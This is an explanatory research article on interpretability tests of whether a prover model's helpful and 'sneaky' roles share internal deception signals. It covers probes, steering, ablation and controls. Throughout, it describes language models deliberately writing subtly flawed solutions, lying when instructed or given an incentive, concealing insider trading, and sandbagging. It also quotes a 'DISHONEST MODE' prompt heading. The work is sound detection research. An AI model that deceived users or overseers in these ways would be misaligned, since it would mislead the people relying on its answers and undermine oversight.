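# Interpretability tests of whether a model's helpful and deceptive roles share internal features

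## One model, two roles, and four accounts of what happens inside

Prover–verifier training teaches a large language model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. One model, the prover, writes a worked solution. A second and usually much smaller model, the verifier, reads the solution and estimates whether its answer is right. The idea goes back to interactive proofs in complexity theory. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) turned it into a game between neural networks, in which the prover argues for an answer whether or not it is true and the verifier has to work out the correct answer.

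At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prompt assigns a single prover either a helpful role, rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing, or a sneaky role, rewarded for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The same weights therefore produce both the honest and the misleading solutions. The text of the solutions cannot show whether the same thing happens inside the network in both roles when the prover misleads its reader.

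### The training game and its reward

In each training round, Kirchner and colleagues first train the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, so that it learns to score the right ones higher. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning against the verifier's scores, choosing its role at random for each problem. In their main runs, the verifier is about a thousandth of the prover's size. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. Any internal feature that marks a misleading solution in a trained prover must therefore have existed before the game or formed within a single round.

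The prover's combined reward is

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,h(x)),\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,h(x))\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,s(x)),\ 1-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,s(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $h(x)$ is the solution the prover writes in the helpful role, and $s(x)$ is the solution it writes in the sneaky role. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over problems. The verifier's score $v$, from 0 to 1, measures how convincing a solution is. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ equals 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the intermediate steps. Each role's term has a weight of one half because the two roles are equally likely. The sneaky term uses one minus the indicator, so a wrong answer counts as success.

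The function $r(v,q)$ turns the score $v$ and the success flag $q$ into a reward, and it must meet two conditions. Any solution that fits its role ($q=1$) must earn more than any solution that does not ($q=0$), even if the latter is more convincing. Among solutions that fit their role, those with higher scores must earn more.

The reward that worked best in practice sometimes breaks the rule that role comes before persuasion. Kirchner and colleagues subtract the batch average from the verifier's score, which leaves a relative score $V'$. A solution with $V'$ above zero earns $+V'$ if it fits its role and $-V'$ if it does not. Every other solution earns −1, whether it is right or wrong. If the prover is in the helpful role and cannot solve a problem, a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3, while one that scores below average earns −1. So the helpful role also creates some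 pressure towards persuasive wrong answers, at least on problems the prover cannot solve. This pressure follows from the formula alone, but how often a trained helpful prover responds to it has to be measured.

The two prompts differ by one paragraph. Both instruct the model to explain every step to a user who is learning mathematics. The sneaky version adds a passage headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", which requests a subtle flaw that changes the answer and presents the flaw as a study aid. Over successive rounds the flaws did grow subtler. Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes, later ones were mostly sound apart from a local fault, and human contractors working against the clock caught fewer of them. (The human result comes from a pilot whose design Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed.)

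### Lie, error and misleading omission

One sneaky solution from the later rounds answers a problem about two flatmates who paint 1,150 square feet of wall and split the cost of the paint. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. The network may have computed 2.875 and written 3.25, or it may have divided incorrectly, and the written solution would look the same in either case.

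Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define these cases separately. A lie is a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention that someone should accept it. An error is a false belief, sincerely reported. A misleading omission contains no false statement but misleads the reader by leaving something out. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their benchmark, but omissions matter for any lie detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a good deal without asserting anything false.

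*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a later variant of the game that splits the prover's job between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solver's work in either a faithful or a sneaky role. In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. The untrained solver (Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta) answers 126 because it never adds the first day's 42. After eight rounds of training, the sneaky translator also answers 126, but its prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction to end with a different one.

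The solver gives 126 by mistake, while the translator's 126 is about as close to a lie as such a system comes. Both of the translator's numbered steps, 42 books yesterday and 126 today, are true. Only the last line, which gives 126 as the answer, is false. The faithful translator's solution from the same round is nearly identical and also skips the addition, but it gives the correct answer, 168.

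Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the true answer so that it doesn't have to implicitly solve the problem to avoid the right result. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover doesn't get this help. Solving the problem helps it avoid the right answer but isn't always necessary, since almost any number is a wrong answer to a sum, and a prover that cannot solve the problem may get it wrong without hiding anything. Llama-2-7b-chat solved only 9.6% of Kim and Lee's test problems before training, so most of its wrong answers can be explained without deception. When Kim and Lee re-ran the original game on this model, they gave the sneaky prover the answer there too, because training was otherwise too slow.

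OpenAI's prover was much stronger. Kim and Lee put its helpful role's accuracy at about 60%, and in Kirchner and colleagues' runs the sneaky role's accuracy fell below 10%. If both figures held on the same problems, the helpful role would be right and the sneaky role wrong on at least half of them. The sneaky role's answers to those problems could be lies. On many of the other problems, it might simply be mistaken.

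An experimenter needs some measure of belief to sort the candidates. Ren and colleagues ask the model each question three times without any pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record no belief if the replies conflict. The obvious version for a prover is to pose each problem several times in the helpful role and keep only the problems it solves every time. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use a similar filter in one experiment in *Can LLMs Lie?*, keeping questions that the model rarely gets wrong when it answers plainly and almost always gets wrong when told to lie. Without the filter, honest mistakes would count as lies, because their basic measure of lying is one minus the probability of a true answer under an intent to lie.

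Finding the right answer inside the network would not settle the matter either. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition in a model that had not been asked to deceive. They could recover the correct sum from its internal state even when its output was wrong. A trace of 2.875 in the painting problem could likewise come from a slip between computing the number and writing it down.

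Intent is even less clear. In Kirchner and colleagues' prompt, the user asks for the flaw, supposedly to learn from it, so it is odd to say that the user is being deceived. Training actually pushes the prover to fool the verifier, which the prompt never mentions. Kim and Lee's prompt, by contrast, states that the goal is deception and describes a game against a verifier. Results from one prover need not hold for the other, even though the two games have nearly the same reward.

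### What can be measured inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, and the running total is the residual stream. Huan and colleagues write it as

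$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, which moves information between tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of a block that works on each token separately. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and translated its intermediate activations into words. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared there before the model had written any of its reply.

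A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over a hundred correct solutions, average them over a hundred wrong ones, and subtract one average from the other. The meaning of the result depends on the examples. A truth direction separates statements that the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A deception direction separates deceptive responses from honest ones, though the property it tracks may not be deception itself. These two directions can differ because a sneaky solution, like the one in the library example, may consist almost entirely of true statements.

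A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Sun and colleagues' probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model's arithmetic was correct. Such accuracy shows that a linear rule can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

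The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small discriminator to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by reading their text. Its AUROC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last, so the obvious differences in style had gone. When they instead used a reward that gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit its role, the two styles remained easy to tell apart. A probe on the activations of a prover trained with that reward could score very well by detecting style alone.

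Probes only observe. Steering intervenes, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

Huan and colleagues derived their $v$ from 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt elicited the truth and the other a lie. A positive $\lambda$ made the model lie more, and a negative $\lambda$ made it lie less.

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity to test whether a behaviour depends on it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces $h$ with $h - (h\cdot v)\,v$, which leaves no component along $v$. A coarser version switches off whole parts of the network. When Huan and colleagues zeroed 12 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads, its rate of lying on simple questions fell to its rate of ordinary mistakes. When they told the model to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, it described a line cook from New Orleans, but with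 20 heads off it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts without anyone having to choose a property to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent, or feature. One latent might, for example, be active only where an addition problem involves carrying a digit. Latents can also be used as inputs to a probe. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* describes a probe that takes each latent's highest value across a text and fits a classifier to the latents that correlate best with the label.

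### Four hypotheses, and a mixture

Under the shared-representation hypothesis, the same internal signal marks misleading output whichever role is active. *Telling FIBS* (2026) relies on a similar assumption about deception in general. It trains probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material, each labelled by whether it contains a knowing falsehood. According to the paper's full title, such probes detect sabotage effectively. Using a single label for such varied material makes most sense if the falsehoods share some internal feature, though a probe trained on that much data could also learn many unrelated cues.

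Under the separate-representations hypothesis, misleading output has a different internal signal in each role. This is plausible for a prover because a sneaky solution has to be wrong from the outset, so the network can plan the flaw. A misleading solution in the helpful role might instead begin as an honest attempt and become a bluff when the calculation fails. The title of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion for deception more broadly. Its probes were trained on simple factual statements, under instructions such as pretending to be a deceptive person, and tested on ten richer datasets.

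Under the persona-switch hypothesis, the model has no special signal for a lie. The roles differ in which character the model simulates, and producing wrong solutions is part of the sneaky character's normal behavior. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that, in role-play generally, a model might represent that it is playing someone who would deny a fact, or might even hold different beliefs while it plays the part. If so, the belief test described above fails, because what the prover "believes" in the helpful role is weak evidence of what it believes in the sneaky one. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* gives a reason to think that the simulated character matters. When researchers had one model write both sides of a conversation, the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not.

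Another account, the compliance hypothesis, is that the model treats producing a wrong solution as an instruction to follow, and the signal tracks obedience. Kirchner and colleagues' study-aid prompt fits this reading well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers some experimental support. It describes probes that separated honest from deceptive instructions even when the experimenters inserted responses that stated no value and so contained no lie. Those probes must have been responding to something else, most plausibly the instruction.

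Shared and separate signals can also coexist. Suppose that a misleading solution in role $r$ shifts the activations by $\alpha c + \beta_r d_r$, where $c$ is a direction common to both roles and $d_r$ belongs to one role only. The representation is fully shared if $\beta_r$ is zero in both roles, and fully separate if $\alpha$ is zero. Otherwise, a detector trained on one role would partly work on the other. This mixed case is easy to mistake for full separation. Huan and colleagues report that lies of omission and lies of commission are linearly separable in activation space, but this doesn't rule out a shared signal, because two kinds of lie can differ from each other along one direction and both differ from honest answers along another.

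The sneaky role is an easy source of labelled examples of deception, because the prompt requests a wrong answer and a grader confirms that the answer is wrong. An overseer wants to catch deception in the helpful role, where nobody requested it and no label exists. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently call deceptive or honest. If the two roles share a signal, examples from the sneaky role could fill that gap, and a detector built on them could also catch deception in the helpful role. Under the other accounts, the detector might miss it.

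Wrong solutions are common in the honest role. Kim and Lee's trained solver was right on only 57% of test problems, and their faithful translator almost always kept the solver's answer, so it had to write up the wrong ones too. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators are doing the same job, convincing the verifier of a false answer. But the faithful translator never sees the correct answer, so its failures are probably mostly errors rather than lies, and a lie detector should not flag them.

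### Where the evidence comes from

As of October 2026, no interpretability study of a helpful/sneaky prover appears to have been published. Kirchner and colleagues evaluated their provers using verifier scores, accuracy and human readers, and outsiders cannot inspect the internals of GPT-4 family models. Kim and Lee also examined only outputs, but their code is public and their translators start from an open 7-billion-parameter model, so a small laboratory could do an interpretability study of them.

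For now, the evidence has to come from substitutes. The closest is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". This setup also uses a single set of weights and switches roles through the prompt, but it has no verifier and therefore no pressure to be convincing.

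*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares models that were told to deceive with models that merely had an incentive to, which is roughly the difference between the sneaky role and a deceptive helpful role. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, trains probes on instructed lying and simple role-play, while *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests existing probes on characters who assert falsehoods. *Among Us* (2025) tests probes and sparse autoencoders on models playing a social deception game, where lying follows from the aims of the game. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) covers errors that don't come from a deceiver, training probes on 1,400 mathematical solutions, most with a mistake inserted by a program.

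Other studies examine model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault. In some of them, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers produces broadly harmful behaviour (emergent misalignment). Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes it hard to interpret the successes and failures of lie detectors on them.

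## How to separate role, falsehood and deception in an experiment

A prover's wrong solutions from the sneaky role and its right solutions from the helpful role differ in role prompt as well as correctness. The obvious way to look for deception, subtracting one set's average activations from the other's, therefore mixes a role direction with a falsehood direction.

A toy case shows how lopsided the mixture can be. Let $r$ (role) and $f$ (falsehood) be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Suppose the sneaky prompt shifts the activations by $3r$ and a false solution shifts them by $f$. The factor of 3 is an assumption, though not a wild one, since the role prompt can affect every token of a solution and the flaw may sit in a single division. The obvious comparison then gives

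$$d = 3r + f, \qquad \cos(d,r) = \tfrac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95, \qquad \cos(d,f) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. So the supposed deception direction is nearly the same as the role direction. If individual solutions are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a probe along $d$ still separates the two piles with an AUROC of 0.99. Within the helpful role, the same probe detects wrong solutions with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a probe along $f$ reaches 0.76.

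### Two roles by two outcomes

The standard remedy is to keep all four combinations of role and correctness. Add a third vector $g$ of length 1, at right angles to the other two, for anything that marks a wrong solution only in the sneaky role. The average activations, measured from the helpful role's right solutions, are then:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | $0$ | $f$ |
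| Sneaky role | $3r$ | $3r + f + cg$ |

Subtracting right from wrong within each row cancels the role shift. The falsehood direction is $f$ in the helpful role and $f + cg$ in the sneaky role, and the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The cosine is 1 at $c = 0$, where the signal is fully shared, and would be 0 if the sneaky role's direction were $g$ alone, making the signals wholly separate. Values in between can arise in more than one way. The cosine is 0.5 at $c = \sqrt{3}$, where the shared part makes up a quarter of the sneaky direction's squared length, but it is also 0.5 when each direction is half shared and half private signal.

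The sneaky role rarely gave right answers in the runs of Kirchner and colleagues, so that part of the table takes work to fill. Wrong solutions from the helpful role are more common, but they cluster on hard problems, so difficulty could be mistaken for falsehood. Sampling each problem many times and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would control for difficulty.

Nobody appears to have run this design on a prover. The nearest experiment is a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. The paper calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every training example.

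One version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. At its final layer, a probe trained on ally trials recovered the true bit on rival trials with an AUROC of 0.006. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so its low score on the true bit does not show that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, though it had about twice as many training examples and the paper reports no comparison at equal size. In the four reward-trained models where the two probes were compared, the cosine between them was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would have been −1 if the second probe were simply the first with its sign flipped.

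A correctness probe trained only on a prover's helpful solutions would have the same ambiguity, because in the helpful role the correct solution is also the requested one. The two differ in the sneaky role, where the requested solution is wrong.

### A knowing lie in the helpful role

The two-by-two design separates role from falsehood but does not yet isolate deception, because most wrong answers in the helpful role are mistakes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly criticises earlier lie-detection benchmarks for often conflating a model's lack of knowledge with active deception.

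Filtering for knowledge creates a new difficulty. If an experimenter keeps only the problems that the helpful role solves every time, the mistakes disappear and the helpful-and-wrong cell is empty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula that puts a number on the problem. With equal numbers of trials under each instruction, the label "deceptive prompt" agrees with the label "lie" at a rate of

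$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_s\big]$$

where $d_h$ and $d_s$ are the rates of lying under the honest and the deceptive prompt. On the filtered problems $d_h$ is about 0. If the sneaky role still gives wrong answers to 90% of them, $\gamma$ is 0.95. Collecting 25 trials on which the labels disagree would then take about 500 trials, and nearly all 25 would be sneaky solutions that came out right. None would show the helpful role lying.

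The design therefore needs a third condition, in which the helpful role knowingly misleads. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* created such a condition outside mathematics, using an incentive instead of an instruction. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact that the user then asked about. Because the fact was in the prompt, ignorance cannot explain a false reply.

One could add a note to a prover's helpful prompt saying that the verifier rejects any solution that disagrees with its answer key. In the problem about the flatmates' paint, the key would give $100 in one version and the correct $75 in the other. Neither version asks for a false solution, but the $100 key gives a prover that can work out $75 a reason to argue for $100. It is unknown whether a trained helpful prover would do so.

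Sampling the prover repeatedly without the note would check that it can solve the problem. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five responses to each question under a plain assistant prompt before it tests the model playing someone who believes otherwise.

Putting the right answer in the prompt, as Kim and Lee do for their sneaky translator, would guarantee that the model has it, but a probe might then detect only text copied from the prompt. In the secret-bit game, probes could read a stated bit by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and succeeded only in deeper layers.

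### The same text under two prompts

The same-text comparison removes differences in writing style between the two roles. The experimenter gives the model the same finished solution twice, once after the helpful prompt and once after the sneaky prompt, and records the activations on the solution's tokens. Since the tokens are identical, any difference between the two recordings must come from the role prompt, which affects the activations through attention.

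*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains its probes on pairs that place the same factual statement after an honest-person prompt and after a deceptive-person prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses its formula to derive a limitation of this method. Each statement is equally true after either prompt, so the prompt label matches falsehood half the time, which is chance level. A probe trained on such pairs can learn which prompt preceded the statement, but not whether the statement is false.

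The opposite arrangement keeps the prompt fixed and changes the text. In the main dataset of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, every false answer came from a persona such as a flat-earther and every true answer came from the default assistant, so the system prompt alone perfectly predicted whether an answer was true. A second version placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and several probes that had done well fell below chance.

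Combining the two arrangements gives a stricter version of the two-by-two design, which nobody has run on a prover either. The experimenter would take a wrong solution with a single local flaw, write a second version with the flaw corrected, and give the model both texts under both prompts. Comparing prompts on the same text would show the effect of the role, and comparing texts under the same prompt would show the effect of falsehood.

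But the model reads these inserted solutions rather than writing them, so the test might miss a signal that arises only while a model chooses its own words. A positive result would show that the role prompt changes how the model represents a false solution. After a negative result, researchers would still need to repeat the test on solutions that the prover wrote itself.

### What each hypothesis predicts

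With the third condition in place, the experimenter can compute a lie direction for each role by subtracting the average activation over right solutions from the average over knowingly wrong solutions to the same problems. Before comparing the two roles' lie directions, the experimenter should project out the direction that separates honest mistakes from right solutions. Otherwise, a general signal for bad arithmetic could be mistaken for a shared signal of deception. Sun and colleagues' probes for arithmetic errors suggest that a general signal for bad arithmetic exists.

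The predictions below follow from the definitions of the four hypotheses, and no source reports testing them together on a prover. The lie score in the last column is the component of the activations along the sneaky role's lie direction.

| Hypothesis | Probe trained on sneaky lies, tested on helpful lies | Cosine of the two lie directions | Ablating the sneaky lie direction | Same-text comparison: lie score of the wrong text minus that of the right text |
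|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | AUROC well above 0.5 | Near 1 | Fewer lies in both roles | Positive under both prompts |
| Separate representations | Near 0.5 | Near 0 | Fewer lies in the sneaky role only | Positive under the sneaky prompt only |
| Persona switch | Near 0.5 | No stable direction to compare | Little change in either role | Near 0 under both, though the prompt shifts the scores of both texts |
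| Compliance | Below 0.5 | Negative | Fewer lies in the sneaky role, no fewer in the helpful role | Positive under the sneaky prompt, negative under the helpful one |

The compliance hypothesis predicts a reversal because a wrong solution obeys the sneaky prompt and disobeys the helpful one. The near-zero AUROC in the secret-bit game is an example of a reversal. But the prediction holds only if the prover does not treat the incentive as an instruction. If it treats the faulty answer key as an implied order to write $100, it is obeying in both roles, and its results would resemble those of a shared signal.

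If the persona-switch hypothesis is right, the useful direction is the one for the role itself, which an experimenter can learn from correct solutions alone. Ablating that direction should make the sneaky role more truthful. If an incentive works by making the helpful prover adopt the sneaky role, the prover's activations should also move along the role direction when it lies.

Mixed cases would give intermediate values, and some null results are weak evidence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that removing a truth direction did not change the models' behaviour, but the bit was still readable afterwards. Because the ablation had not removed the information, it could not show whether the models used it.

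### Controls

Random directions provide a baseline for both geometry and steering. In activations with 8,192 entries, such as those of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011. Even a cosine of 0.1 would therefore be far above chance, although almost all of each direction would still be unshared. The baseline matters even more for steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* subtracted a fabrication direction, learned from instructed prompts, in scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, and about 97% of the answers became honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average, so more than a third of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model.

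Prompts also need to match in length and wording. To match Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prompt, the helpful prompt would need an equally long extra paragraph with an equally emphatic heading. Matching length alone is a weak control. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two 178-character instructions led the same model to lie on 3% and 86% of rival trials.

Testing one fixed probe on several wordings is also safer than training a new probe for each. Across 14 wordings of the instruction to lie, newly trained probes had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on another wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the wording with the widest gap, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A difference between roles could likewise come from how the probe was fitted rather than from the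 prover.

Two further proposed prompts would separate character from request. The first keeps the sneaky prompt's heading and dishonest character but asks for a correct solution. If the lie score stays high on correct solutions, it is measuring the character. The second uses the helpful prompt to request a wrong solution that is openly labelled as wrong, such as one for a teacher who collects typical mistakes, so the prover knowingly writes something false but deceives nobody.

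Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue for such controls in *Position* because deception probes may react to villainous personas, role-play framing or high-stakes vocabulary. They built test sets containing only honest examples, so every alarm is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses a formatting rule to isolate obedience. The model must put its answer in square brackets, and the experimenters supply a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A prover version of this test could pair a correct solution that breaks the required format with a wrong one that follows it.

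### Whether the reader's knowledge matters

Even a lie direction that survives all these controls does not show whether the prover writes a false answer because the answer will mislead the reader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four ways of inferring too much from deceptive output and tests them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Most of the measurements compare the probabilities a model gives to a truthful and a deceptive reply before it has produced either.

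The first mistake, deferred commitment, is to treat a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. In a guessing game, a prompt told the models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards which option they had chosen, they spread their answers over the ten. The models cannot have settled on a particular option beforehand, because every run had the same text, and so the same internal state, before the question. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models later assigned about 99.9% probability to that answer.

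This applies to the idea that a sneaky prover plans its flaw. If the prover later points to the step where it "hid" the error, it may be constructing the explanation on the spot. Repeated solutions to the same problem under the same prompt also start from identical activations, so a probe at the end of the prompt can estimate how likely a lie is but cannot tell which samples will be wrong. The within-problem comparisons above therefore have to use activations from the solutions themselves.

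Shkolnikov's second mistake, selection misattribution, is to assume that a model preferred whatever it produced. A language model normally samples each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can produce a false answer even when it gave the true one a higher probability. In a test on an equipment log, this happened in about one in five sampled replies, counting only cases where the sampling rule allowed the false answer. For a prover, the remedy is to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong final answers at the point where it writes its answer.

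The third, utility misattribution, is to assume that a model favours a falsehood because it gains something by misleading someone. Shkolnikov tests this with a simulated trading system called Alpha, which has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. The model plays Alpha and is asked whether it received non-public information. In one version, Alpha's manager, Amy, knows nothing about the origin of the trade, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Concealing the tip brings no financial benefit in either version.

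The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the recipient, Amy, did not know than when she did. The size of this effect depended heavily on wording: it was 59 and 25 points for positively phrased questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively phrased ones. A follow-up on what Amy believed was inconclusive, partly because the models did not reliably register one of its conditions.

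A stated objective explained less of the concealment. Telling the models that Alpha's aim was to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, though by less than when it would preserve them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed checks on whether they had registered the payoffs.

The last mistake is emergence misattribution, or crediting a model with inventing a strategy that its prompt or training supplied. In the trading scenario, the models already had an objective and a reason to conceal the tip. Explicitly instructing them to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment. The results suggest that incentives and instructions differ enough to be worth testing in separate conditions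 in a prover experiment.

The test with Amy carries over naturally to a prover facing a verifier, though no source has tried it. Keep the sneaky role and the problem fixed and change one sentence of the prompt. In one version the verifier sees only the solution, and in the other it already has the correct answer. Let $D$ be the deceptive final answer, $100 in the paint problem, and $T$ the true one, $75. Shkolnikov's measure is

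$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

If $q_D$ falls when the verifier already has the answer, the verifier's knowledge affects what the prover tends to write. If the prover is only following a request for a wrong solution, $q_D$ should stay about the same. Mentioning a correct answer might also lower $q_D$, so in a third version someone other than the verifier should have the answer. A separate question should check whether the model can identify who has it. Kim and Lee's prompt suits this test better than Kirchner and colleagues' study-aid prompt because it mentions the verifier.

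Researchers can compare the activations in the same way, by feeding the prover the same wrong solution under each version of the sentence and measuring the lie score. This keeps the role, the text and its falsehood constant and changes only the chance of misleading the verifier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, expect that chance to matter for what they call strategic deception, where a system selects misleading output to advance an objective. Such a system should represent the recipient's beliefs and the benefit of distorting them, in addition to the truth.

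A flat result would be harder to interpret. The verifier never had the correct answer during training, so the prover had no chance to learn to behave differently when it did. The prover could have learned a fixed habit of writing persuasive flaws, which would fool the verifier just as often. Shi and colleagues would class this habit as behavioural deception, a side effect of training.

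## Carrying probes and steering from one kind of deception to another

The first test in the table of predictions checks whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects another, which researchers call transfer. It has the most published evidence of the tests in the table. Several groups have tested transfer between lies that a prompt requests and lies that an incentive produces, which is close to the step from the sneaky role to a helpful role that knowingly misleads. None of these groups tested it on a prover.

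### The transfer test, step by step

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues established the approach in 2025 with a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt the probe on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, and their steps are easy to follow.

Bajwa and Poesio begin by labelling responses as honest or deceptive according to the system prompt. They place each of 306 true facts once after a prompt for an honest assistant and once after a prompt for a deceptive one. They cut the last five words of every fact, so that "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" could still end in a truth or a falsehood.

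They then record the activations at one layer and pool them, because a response has many tokens but needs a single score. They use only the tokens of the shortened fact, since the prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. The simplest pooling methods average the scores of all the tokens or keep only the last token.

Next comes the probe itself. Logistic regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two labels. With averaging, a response of $T$ tokens gets the score

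$$s = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $h_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation entry in the training data. To test transfer, the experimenter keeps $w$, $b$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed and scores responses from a different setting.

Bajwa and Poesio found that their best probes were perfect on facts held out from training, then tested their probes on two new datasets. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario contain identical answers, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on this dataset. In Roleplaying, both versions share a system prompt that gives a character a reason to lie, but one answer is true and the other is false. The best probe reached only 0.706 on this dataset.

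The probe recognised deceptive situations much better than deceptive answers. A prover probe with the same weakness would distinguish the sneaky prompt from the helpful one on identical text but struggle to tell right solutions from wrong ones under either prompt. The original probe, on a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio think the larger model's size explains the gap, but they did not test a larger model.

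A transferred probe can score low because the signal is missing or because the probe reads the wrong part of the model's activations. The last step is therefore to train a second probe in the target setting and compare the scores. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) makes this comparison with the same small Llama model. The transferred probe was trained on Roleplaying and tested on two datasets about concealed insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation). It scored 0.706 and 0.874 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the signal was present in the target settings.

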